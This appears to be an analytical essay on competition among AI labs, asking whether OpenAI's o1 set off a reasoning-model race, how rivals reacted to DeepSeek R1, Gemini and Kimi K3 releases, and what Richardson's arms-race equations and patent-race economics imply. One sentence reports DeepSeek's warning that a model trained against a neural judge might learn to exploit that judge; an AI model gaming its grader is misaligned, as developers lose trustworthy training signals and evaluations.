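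The evidence suggests that o1 influenced DeepSeek by proving that a reasoning model could be built. OpenAI's disclosures explain little, and competitive pressure is a poor explanation for a company that gave its model away. The evidence does not show when DeepSeek started the project or whether it would have done so without o1. Ten weeks is a short time to build even a preview, so some of the work was probably under way before September. Once a lab has a good ordinary model and a recipe, it can produce a reasoning version quickly. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later.

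Information can also leak from a rival's products unintentionally. Guo and colleagues reported that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They said they had not deliberately included such text. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, which made it much harder for that reasoning to spread this way.

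### The other followers

The evidence on Alibaba is thin. Its preview came eleven weeks after OpenAI's release, which is hardly enough time to invent a method and train a model with it, so Alibaba had probably already been working on something similar. OpenAI's release may have persuaded it to invest more in that work, or only to publish a preview sooner, which would be a pull-forward.

Google's first reasoning model seems better explained by commercial pressure. Flash Thinking was an experimental variant of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had released about a week earlier. The January version of Flash Thinking scores only one point higher on the ECI than the ordinary December model, well within the margin of error. Google might have released it to get a reasoning model on the market quickly, though it may also have just wanted feedback on an experiment. Google's serious answer came at the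 end of March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an ECI of 144.6 and overtook o1. By then Google had had more than six months to act on OpenAI's proof.

xAI must have planned most of the work on Grok 3 for other reasons. In notes to its data, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took between 1% and 10% as much computing power as Grok 3's initial training. The initial training would have been necessary for any new flagship model, so o1 could have influenced the reasoning part without having much effect on the rest of the schedule.

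Anthropic's change was larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points higher than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from four months earlier, and almost as high as o1. Proof and pressure are both plausible explanations, and we can't distinguish them by the dates. Proof is plausible because Anthropic had enough time between September and February to respond to OpenAI with a substantial research effort. Pressure is plausible because Anthropic sells models to programmers, and programming was one of the areas in which people preferred o1-preview.

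With R1, DeepSeek disclosed what OpenAI had withheld, publishing the training recipe, the model's weights and an account of failed attempts. It also warned that using a neural network to judge answers might teach the model to exploit the judge. Other labs could now avoid some dead ends. But Alibaba and Google had released their first reasoning models before R1, and xAI and Anthropic released theirs only four or five weeks after it. The disclosure therefore cannot have done much to start the race, though it may have sped up later models.

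R1's written reasoning could help smaller developers much more. DeepSeek used it to train six smaller models, a process called distillation. One of them, with about 7 billion weights, solved 55.5% of the AIME problems and beat Alibaba's much larger QwQ. Guo and colleagues also found that one of Alibaba's ordinary models did better when trained on R1's reasoning than when trained directly with reinforcement learning. A developer with access to a strong model's chains of thought can therefore skip some of the most expensive work, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hide o1's chains.

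From late January 2025, rivals had both o1 and R1 to respond to. Either could have prompted Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is hard to attribute those releases to one or the other. This problem doesn't arise for the releases of 2024.

### Would the race have begun without o1?

In an online debate about whether any single lab should stop, one commenter argued that other labs put vast resources into reinforcement learning on chains of thought only after OpenAI deployed an impressive demonstration. The commenter conceded that everybody had been thinking about the method and running small experiments. A second participant added that breakthroughs often come from a few people whose direction is unpopular until it succeeds, so someone else would not necessarily have had the same idea a month later.

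The later growth in computing power used for reinforcement learning fits this argument. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, took about 10% as much computing power as the model's initial training. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, it estimated somewhere between 10% and 100%. The upper figure came from a slide xAI showed at the launch. These are rough estimates, and labs might have increased their use of reinforcement learning anyway once they saw their own results improve.

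People who think the race would have started anyway can point to years of work published before o1. Guo and colleagues cited studies of step-by-step rewards from 2022 and 2023, and of several kinds of search from 2024. In its introduction to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital said that combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had been a "holy grail" for many leading labs. This is promotional copy, but it suggests that OpenAI was not the only lab interested.

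These positions are compatible, because one is mainly about money and the other about knowledge. A lab can know about a method for years and assign three people to it, then move a hundred people to it in a week after a competitor's success. Other labs learned from o1 how much they could gain by investing heavily in the method.

Given DeepSeek's early work, o1 probably brought that company's reasoning model forward by months rather than years. The gain may have been larger at labs that had experimented less. A better estimate would require knowing how much computing power each lab gave to reinforcement learning in the summer of 2024 and again that winter. If the figure at Google or Anthropic was already rising steeply before o1 came out in September, o1 deserves little credit for what they did next.

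### When did progress speed up?

Benchmark data seem at first to rule out o1 as the cause of the general acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. OpenAI did not release o1-preview until five months after that change.

The April date is less decisive than it looks because of how it was estimated. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that held the highest score when they came out, between late 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the change of slope, and 8 April 2024 gave the closest fit. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before o1-preview's release.

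However, Epoch required the two lines to meet. If progress jumped when reasoning models appeared and then continued at a faster rate, a fit that allows no jump has to start the steeper line early to reach the higher scores in time. A later Epoch AI analysis fitted separate lines to ordinary models, which improved by 6 points a year, and reasoning models, which improved by 14. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the ordinary one. Extended backwards, the lines would cross in early February 2024, seven months before any of the reasoning models came out. A sudden jump in September could therefore produce an apparent turning point in the spring.

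Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the view that reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compared how well they predicted later scores. Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Epoch cautioned that several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on any one measure.

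Some acceleration probably preceded o1. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best ECI score rose by only 0.3 points. It then rose by 3.5 points in less than four months, ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. None of these was a reasoning model. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the faster rise may be partly noise, but if it was real, o1 did not cause it.

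The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI noted that the three measures showing acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and labs can easily use reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs had not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

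Even if reasoning models account for most of the acceleration, the release of o1 may not. If ordinary models had kept improving at 6 points a year, they would have reached o1's score around April 2026, about sixteen months after OpenAI released it. Sixteen months is a rough estimate of how much sooner the technique produced that score, and it is probably too high, because labs put less effort into ordinary models once they had something better. It would measure the effect of the release only if no other lab would have developed the technique in the meantime.

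The frontier trend is also weak evidence about competitors, because OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a new high on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026. Google made two and Anthropic one. A lab can push up the frontier on its own while its rivals keep improving at the same rate as before.

The rivals' own scores show a much smaller change. Anthropic's best model improved by about 11.5 points a year between July 2023 and October 2024, and about 14 a year from then until November 2025. DeepSeek gained about 13 points a year between its V2 and V3 models in 2024, and about 14 a year between V3 and V3.2 in 2025. Both were catching up before o1, which is usually easier than leading, so they might have slowed down without the new technique. But these figures don't suggest that o1 doubled either company's rate of improvement, which the break in the frontier trend might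 lead one to expect.

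## Do rivals respond to capability or to publicity?

OpenAI's o1 was both a large technical advance and big news, so we can't tell whether rivals rushed to respond to the advance or to the publicity. Releases with much of one and little of the other are more useful. The clearest comparison is between two models that DeepSeek released within four weeks of each other. The second got far more public attention, but at least one competitor thought the first was the more impressive piece of work.

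### Why R1 and not V3?

DeepSeek released V3, the model it built R1 on, on 26 December 2024. It put the computing cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DealStreetAsia's *DeepSeek's R1 model 'impressive', says OpenAI chief Altman* later reported that this figure had drawn attention around the world. But investors did not sell, and no leading US lab announced a change of plan.

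R1 followed on 20 January 2025, and the markets barely moved for several days. Excitement grew over the following weekend, and by Monday 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its value that day, roughly $590 billion. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) uses that Monday, a week after the release, as the peak of public attention. Altman replied publicly the same day. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* quotes him praising what R1 could do for its price and promising that "we will pull up some releases".

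R1 did not change between 20 and 27 January. OpenAI must have known about it from the start, since DeepSeek had published R1's scores next to o1's. Only the attention it received had changed, so publicity best explains the timing of Altman's promise, though he may have begun to respond privately before then.

It is harder to explain why R1 drew so much more attention than V3, but capability is part of the reason. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, judged R1 broadly level with o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, based on the scores published at release. R1 trailed o1 by three points on the ECI, so it did not raise the public frontier but came close to the best model anyone could use. V3 had been further behind. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, thought V3 nearly matched US models that were seven to ten months older.

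Even so, Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and R1 "much less interesting". V3 contained new engineering that made training cheaper, while R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, probably at very little extra cost. He wrote that V3 should have made people take notice a month earlier, and that Anthropic had certainly noticed.

Price mattered to investors, though it doesn't explain the delay. The training cost that alarmed them was V3's and had been public for a month, but it was easier to dismiss while DeepSeek's cheap model was only decent. R1 added a price for using a reasoning model. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.19 per million of output, while o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. Taboga argues that investors concluded from these figures that AI companies would need fewer chips.

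Rival labs had less reason to be surprised by the cost of training DeepSeek's V3. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. He also put V3's quality behind that of the leading US models by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. On those figures, a model as good as V3 should cost about eight times less to train than the US models of a year before, and he thought DeepSeek was at best keeping to that trend. Amodei had reasons to call the result ordinary, since he was a competitor and was arguing that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for US controls on chip exports. But he also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes the gap much smaller than the headlines suggested.

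Openness explains little of the difference between the reactions to V3 and R1, because DeepSeek published the weights of both. Alibaba had also released the weights of a reasoning model in November without causing similar alarm. Surprise explains more. Amodei noted that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in costs. He also suspected that people were drawn to R1 because, unlike o1, it showed its reasoning. DeepSeek's app was also free, while OpenAI offered o1 only to paying customers, so many people were trying a reasoning model for the first time.

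OpenAI's response was less dramatic than the stock market's. Altman said in December 2025 that the company had declared a code red over DeepSeek (Rogelberg, 2025). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) counts two price cuts within days and treats the launch of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January as a response to R1. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024 and planned to release it around the end of January, so the model arrived on schedule. Altman also said that OpenAI's research focus would not change (The Decoder, 2025). By his account, R1 led OpenAI to release some things sooner but did not change what it was developing.

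The fall in Nvidia's shares is an even worse guide to the pace of development. Investors were betting that labs would buy fewer chips, but Altman said that computing power mattered more than ever. Taboga found that demand for AI chips did not fall in the eighteen months after R1. DeepSeek did affect openness, as US labs responded in part by releasing open-weight models of their own.

### Kimi K3, or R1 without the low price

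Like R1, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a Chinese model with public weights that came close to the best US models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked it third on its composite index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's performance surprised the market, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*.

K3 was not especially cheap, however. Taboga compared the cost of running the whole index on each model, which depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as their price. K3 cost $2,437, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $3,443 and Fable 5 $5,631. K3 was therefore 29% cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1's token prices had been 96% lower than o1-preview's.

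The broad US stock indices fell about as much over K3 as they had over R1, with the S&P 500 down 1.5% both times. But Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and the largest losses were at two other Chinese labs, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Before K3, Zhipu had made the best open-weight model on the index. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but earn their money from many other products, fell by about 1%, and Xiaomi rose.

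Taboga interprets the pattern as a response to news about competition, which hurt the labs whose products K3 could most easily replace. That is plausible and supports the view that R1's price caused much of the damage to Nvidia. Taboga calls the figures descriptive because an earnings season, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran all overlapped with K3's release. Investors had also already been through a market fall set off by a cheap Chinese model, and may have learned from it.

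Rivals' response is less clear. Taboga writes that US companies responded with rapid product releases, though by 2026 they were releasing models rapidly anyway. Alibaba hinted within days that it would soon publish the weights of its next model, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all, which limited how many customers it could take from rivals.

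### Ten days from code red to GPT-5.2

With Gemini 3 Pro, Google had both a better model and plenty of publicity. It released the model on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.4 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 150.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro.

On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that he asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and postponed advertising and work on AI agents. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. With an ECI of 153.8, it regained first place by 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

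OpenAI cannot have started GPT-5.2 in response to the code red. Goldman reported that Altman had already promised in the memo to release a reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI executives said that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that it must therefore have been finished before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building the model for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it was coming out that week.

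Simo had an interest in denying that OpenAI had rushed, but GPT-5.2's training data supports her account. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge cutoff is the end of August 2025, while the cutoff for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is September 2024. OpenAI had therefore done substantial new training on recent text, which it could not have done in ten days.

The alarm could have added only a little development work to GPT-5.2, which came out 23 days after Gemini 3. If everyone working on it had gone 50% faster for that whole period, OpenAI would have gained less than two weeks of work, or five days if they had sped up only for the ten days after the memo. The release date could have moved by much more, because a lab can shorten testing or skip a planned wait. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the original date, so GPT-5.2 might have come out a month early or exactly on time.

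Any lasting effect would have to show up in later models. According to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025), Altman planned for the code red to last eight weeks and end with a second large update in late January. Moving people to ChatGPT also took them off other work, including agents, which are closer to the frontier than a smoother chatbot is. An emergency like this could improve a company's main product while slowing some of its more advanced research.

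Altman also expected to declare a code red once or twice a year for a long time, and compared a new competitor to a pandemic, where acting early matters most. A code red therefore reflects what executives fear will happen. According to Windows Central, Altman later said that Gemini 3 had done less damage than OpenAI first feared, although it had exposed weaknesses in the company's product strategy, as DeepSeek had.

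OpenAI had good reason to worry about losing users even before Gemini 3. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by autumn. Some of that growth followed the August launch of Nano Banana, an image generator that became popular on social media. The ECI does not test image generation. Kahn and colleagues also cited a Menlo Ventures estimate that OpenAI's share of business spending on AI models had fallen to 27%, behind Anthropic's 40%. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

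### A new high on a bad day for attention

Google had also led the index earlier in the year, when Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1. Google released that model on 25 March 2025, the day OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within hours people were filling social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Developers noticed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it got far less public attention.

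OpenAI does not seem to have declared an emergency over the model. Kahn and colleagues mention earlier code reds over threats "ranging from" DeepSeek to Claude, wording that could include others. This case appears to best support the view that rivals respond to publicity, because the model took first place, few people outside the field noticed, and its main rival seems to have stayed calm.

But OpenAI did change its plans soon afterwards. In February, Altman had said that the company would include o3 in GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. On 4 April, ten days after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, he reversed this, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. Altman gave other reasons, including that combining everything in GPT-5 had proved harder than expected. We can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed. If it did, OpenAI responded to a better model without any public alarm.

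OpenAI released o3 22 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 23 days after Gemini 3. As far as we know, it treated only one of the two Google launches as an emergency, though the gaps were nearly the same. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI releases models often. If a lab launches something every six weeks, there is about an even chance that it will launch something within three weeks of a rival's release on a random day. A short gap between two launches is therefore very weak evidence that one caused the other.

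| Release | Capability | Publicity | What rivals did | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | Below the best US models, close on some tasks | Modest | Anthropic took notice; no announced response | No date known |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | ECI 139.7, 3.0 below o1 | Very high, after a week's delay | OpenAI declared a code red, promised earlier releases, cut prices and launched o3-mini, already scheduled | Promise after 7 days, o3-mini after 11 |
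| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | ECI 144.6, 1.9 above o1 | Low outside the industry | No known alarm; OpenAI decided to release o3 separately after all | Decision after 10 days, o3 after 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | ECI 153.4, 2.9 above GPT-5 Pro | High | OpenAI declared a code red and launched GPT-5.2, already built | Code red after 13 days, GPT-5.2 after 23 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Third on the Artificial Analysis index | High | US labs released new products; Alibaba hinted at an open-weight model | Alibaba within days |

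### What best predicts a response?

The size of a release's measured gain predicts rivals' alarm poorly. R1 trailed o1 and still led OpenAI to declare a code red, while Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new high and apparently didn't. Capability must still matter, though. R1, K3 and both Gemini models were all close to the best available, and OpenAI would not have been alarmed by a much weaker model, however famous. Being near the frontier seems to matter more than being a point or two ahead of it.

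Salience predicts rivals' responses better. It fits R1, Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it explains why Altman replied to R1 on the day DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT. Claude does not fit as well, because OpenAI declared a code red over it too, though Anthropic has never had an app nearly as popular as ChatGPT. Claude is strongest with programmers and businesses, the customers OpenAI most wants.

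A threat to revenue explains all three known code reds. DeepSeek offered users free what OpenAI charged for, Claude was winning business customers, and Google could put Gemini in front of billions of people who already used its products. A threat to revenue also fits Google's response to ChatGPT, since Google had advertising to protect, and the fall in Zhipu's shares after K3, though share prices reflect investors' fears, not what Zhipu's managers did. Of the three explanations, the threat to revenue looks like the best predictor of an executive's alarm. But it is also the easiest to fit to events afterwards, since almost any good model threatens somebody's revenue. It is also hard to separate from salience, because a rival's popularity is often the first sign that customers may leave.

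Five cases cannot settle this. OpenAI is the main responder in most of them, so they may reflect Altman's habits more than how labs in general behave. Journalists also covered these cases because something dramatic happened. Outsiders learn of a code red only when someone leaks a memo or an executive mentions it in an interview. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, describing code reds as a way to focus the company on one topic, so some may have had little to do with any rival's launch. A fairer sample would cover every release near the frontier, including forgotten ones, and look for changes in rivals' plans after each.

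The selection probably understates the effect of capability, because researchers can respond to a technical advance without announcing it. Anthropic noticed V3 a month before the public noticed R1, and Amodei expected US and Chinese labs to adopt any efficiency improvements they had not already found. Gemini 3 may have had a similar effect. Google said that part of its improvement came from the initial stage of training, which surprised many people who thought labs had already got most of what they could from that stage. That gave OpenAI's researchers a reason to try again with larger or better training runs, and the results would have taken far longer than 23 days to appear.

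## What do arms race models say about releases?

In the cases so far, one lab released a model and another hurried to respond. In a race, that response also alarms the first lab and makes it hurry too, so the first response may be only part of a release's effect. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, pioneered the mathematics of this feedback between armed countries. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War.

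### Richardson's two equations

Let \(x\) and \(y\) be the levels of arms of two countries. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out, Richardson assumed that they change over time according to

\[
\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.
\]

The first country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and \(k\) measures how strongly it reacts. It arms more slowly the more arms it already has, because they are expensive, and \(a\) measures how strongly this slows it. The constant \(g\), which Richardson called grievance, is a drive to arm that would exist even if the rival had no arms. For the second country, the corresponding constants are \(l\), \(b\) and \(h\).

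If \(ab\) is greater than \(kl\), restraint outweighs reaction and both countries settle at steady levels:

\[
x^* = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl}, \qquad y^* = \frac{lg + ah}{ab - kl}.
\]

Suppose \(a = b = 1\), \(k = l = 0.5\) and \(g = h = 1\). Both countries settle at 2. If neither reacted to the other, each would settle at 1, so half of each country's arms are a response to the other's. If \(g\) rises to 2 and nothing else changes, the first country settles at 3.33 and the second at 2.67. The second country's own drive has not changed, so its extra 0.67 is entirely a response to the first country. The first country would have stopped at 3 if the second had stayed at 2, so its last 0.33 is a response to the second country's increase.

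With \(k = l = 1.2\), reaction outweighs restraint. The formula now gives a resting point of −5 for both countries, which they cannot reach from positive starting amounts, and their arms grow without limit. If both started with no arms, each would have 8.6 after five units of time and 32 after ten.

Countries that would both rather disarm can also end up in a race. If \(k\) and \(l\) stay at 1.2 but \(g\) and \(h\) are −1, the countries escalate when both start above 5 and disarm when both start below 5. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, connects this case to Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (\(g\) or \(h\)) is only defensiveness (\(k\) or \(l\)).

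Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two, \(K(y - x)\), instead of to the rival's total. This version always settles. With \(K = 1.2\) for each, both countries settle at 1, and raising one country's \(g\) to 2 moves them only to 1.65 and 1.35. Richardson judged this version inadequate because arms races do happen, though he had no doubt that this kind of rivalry has some effect. It may describe AI labs better than armies, since labs usually declare a code red in reaction to being overtaken.

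### One burst or a lasting push

To apply the equations to labs, let \(x\) and \(y\) be the speeds at which two labs' models improve, say in ECI points a year. \(k\) is how strongly a lab reacts to its rival's speed, \(a\) covers whatever holds the lab back, such as the cost of chips, and \(g\) covers its own reasons for going fast, such as revenue or a belief in its mission. The effect-based definition concerns the rival's induced response, the 0.67, while the capability-based definition concerns what the first lab built.

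The rival's gain depends on whether the first lab speeds up permanently. If it does, as when \(g\) rises to 2, the rival eventually moves a third faster and reaches in eighteen months a level of capability that would have taken it two years. This is the faster-rate schedule described earlier, in which the gain grows with every milestone.

Suppose instead that a single push raises the first lab's speed from 2 to 3 but leaves its drive unchanged. Both labs' speeds gradually return to 2. In the meantime, the rival builds an extra 0.67 units of capability, which would normally take it about four months, so it reaches every later milestone that much sooner.

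In a runaway race with \(k = l = 1.2\), \(g = h = 1\) and both labs moving at 2 when a single burst comes, the rival's eventual gain is again about four months, because it was already going to accelerate. A burst matters most to reluctant labs near the tipping point. If \(g = h = -1\) and both labs are moving at 4.8, they will slow down by themselves, but a burst that takes one of them to 5.8 lifts their average above 5 and starts a race. Amodei's defence that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" fits this model, in which a release that starts a race has a much larger effect than one that joins it. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how close the labs were to the tipping point in November 2022.

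### Where labs differ from countries

Richardson's equations have two players, but AI has at least half a dozen. Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. Suppose three labs each react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6 and restrain themselves with a strength of 1. Any two would settle down, but all three together would not, because each lab's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint. A new competitor can therefore push the others into a runaway race without releasing anything remarkable. This is a reason not to judge Anthropic's entry only by whether Claude's launches surprised anyone.

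Countries in the model also see each other's arms continuously. But a lab sees a rival's progress mainly when the rival launches something, and between launches it has to guess. When a launch comes, the lab may react to an old fact that has just become visible, as investors did with the cost of training DeepSeek's V3.

Labs also share suppliers. If one lab places a huge order for chips, others may have to wait for theirs, so its effort both alarms them and slows them down. Richardson's \(k\) combines the two effects into one number, which could be negative if chips were scarce enough.

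Arms race models fit worst when a release spreads knowledge. In the equations, a rival progresses faster only by putting in more effort. But when DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, other developers could make more progress with the same effort. We could represent this as a fall in \(a\), since progress now takes less effort, but then the release has changed one of the constants that were supposed to stay fixed while we measured its effect.

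Some of these problems are as old as the model. Smith notes that \(a\) could stand for exhaustion, for the speed at which a country adjusts to the level of arms it wants, or for bureaucratic inertia, and that the equation is the same in each case. Richardson said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Executives think ahead at least some of the time, and may foresee that a launch will prompt competitors to respond.

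### Rising together without reacting

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary spent £199.2 million on defence in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913. He treated the four countries as two alliances and assumed that both had the same \(k\) and \(a\). The yearly increase in total spending should then rise linearly with the total, with slope \(k - a\). He found a slope of about 0.73 and called the fit marvellously good.

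He had only four points to fit and, worse, the slope gives only the difference between \(k\) and \(a\), not their separate values. Exactly the same line would result if \(k\) were zero, so that neither alliance reacted to the other, and \(a\) were −0.73, so that each country's spending drove its own growth through arms manufacturers and their friends in government.

Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data. Both sides may also be responding to a third country. In AI, cheaper chips, a newly published training method or a surge in investment could speed up every lab in the same year, and their scores would rise together even if no lab reacted to the others' releases.

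Researchers have since fitted versions of Richardson's equations to many countries' military spending, and most surveys find little evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan looked like the strongest example of one between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Dieter Senghaas, a critic whom Smith quotes, thought national armaments policies were self-driven and called the action-reaction account "highly dubious, if not completely false".

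The fiercest argument about arms races was over the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that a nuclear build-up by either side would necessarily trigger a reaction from the other. According to the theory that developed from this view, American planners always overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response, and so forced the Soviets to build more.

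Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, checked the claim that the US overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defence secretaries had given Congress. His *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974) reported that the actual number exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. US spending on strategic forces had meanwhile fallen far below its 1956–61 plateau. He argued that the word "race" makes no sense unless a side is at least increasing its forces.

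Wohlstetter also denied that a bigger threat must produce a bigger response. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he recalled that McNamara had decided against a thick missile defence of American cities because Soviet missiles would have made it futile. In the 1950s, Americans had spent heavily on air defence partly because they underestimated future Soviet rockets. If "reaction" can mean doing more, less or the same, he wrote, the action-reaction theory is a "portentous tautology".

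His figures are good evidence against an automatic spiral, but they don't show that the two countries ignored each other. He was just as sceptical of the rival theory that the American armed services were racing among themselves. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) argues that the reactions were real but came at different speeds, and were strongest when new missile technologies were maturing. It also cites Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, who thought the Soviets kept adding to their forces whether the Americans sped up or slowed down. In Richardson's terms, Brown was describing a country with a large drive of its own.

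AI labs pass Wohlstetter's minimum test for an arms race, since their spending and their models' scores have both been rising quickly. But his other objection applies to them. A rival's release can make a project look either urgent or hopeless, so if launches and cancellations both count as reactions, anything a lab does can be called a reaction.

To measure how strongly labs react to each other, we would want a period when one lab acted and the others had no other reason to change their plans. Such periods have become rare. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024. The count runs to about the end of June 2026, since Epoch published it in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in early July. The median model led for about seven weeks. If a rival needs six months to train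 a new model in response to a release, three or four more models will typically have taken the lead by then, and the rival's model could be a response to any of them.

However, the count is of models rather than labs. OpenAI made most of the reasoning models that set records in this period, so it was often beating its own earlier models. A lab that releases several strong models in a row may not be reacting to competitors.

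### When a lead discourages rivals

Some economic models of races between companies predict that a competitor's progress will make a firm give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modeled two firms pursuing an invention that only the first to succeed can patent. Each firm pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and its chance of success grows with experience. The patent is worth enough to repay one firm's research but not both firms'.

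In this set-up a head start of a single day can decide the race. If both firms keep going, the one that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The other firm knows it would have to quit then, so it quits now to save money. But it stays in if it can leapfrog the leader, for example because the research has two stages and it might get lucky in the first. It may also stay if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay, which gives it time to catch up unseen. In these cases, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower drops out only if the leader gets far enough ahead.

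A release could therefore slow some rivals down, giving them a negative gain. This seems unlikely among the leading labs, because a lab that loses first place can hope to regain it within months and there is no single patent to win. It is more plausible for a small company that was planning to train its own model and decides to build on someone else's instead. The theory also fits the earlier finding that a release seems to alarm rivals when it comes close to the best models, whether or not it narrowly beats them.

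The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than an outsider does, because part of the new profit only replaces the old. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search company earns 100 a year and would earn 105 if it added a chatbot. The chatbot is worth only 5, so the company may not release one. If a competitor then launches a chatbot and takes some of its customers, the company will earn 80 without a chatbot of its own and 95 with one. The same product is now worth 15. This may explain Google's behaviour in the winter of 2022–23. ChatGPT could have made releasing a chatbot more worthwhile for Google even if Google learned nothing about chatbots from it.

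Other models disagree about whether an incumbent will spend more on research than a challenger. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will spend more on the next invention, because it loses its monopoly if the challenger invents it first. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated the outcome of research as uncertain and found that the challenger invests more. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, found that the incumbent invests more in markets that anyone can enter, provided it can commit to its research spending in advance.

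In at least one real industry, firms trailing the leader innovated more. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found this pattern among disk drive makers, who competed to store more data in the same space. The pattern was weaker when there were many entrants or when firms made drives for their own use. It may therefore also be weaker for Google and Meta, which use their AI models in their own products as well as offering them to others.

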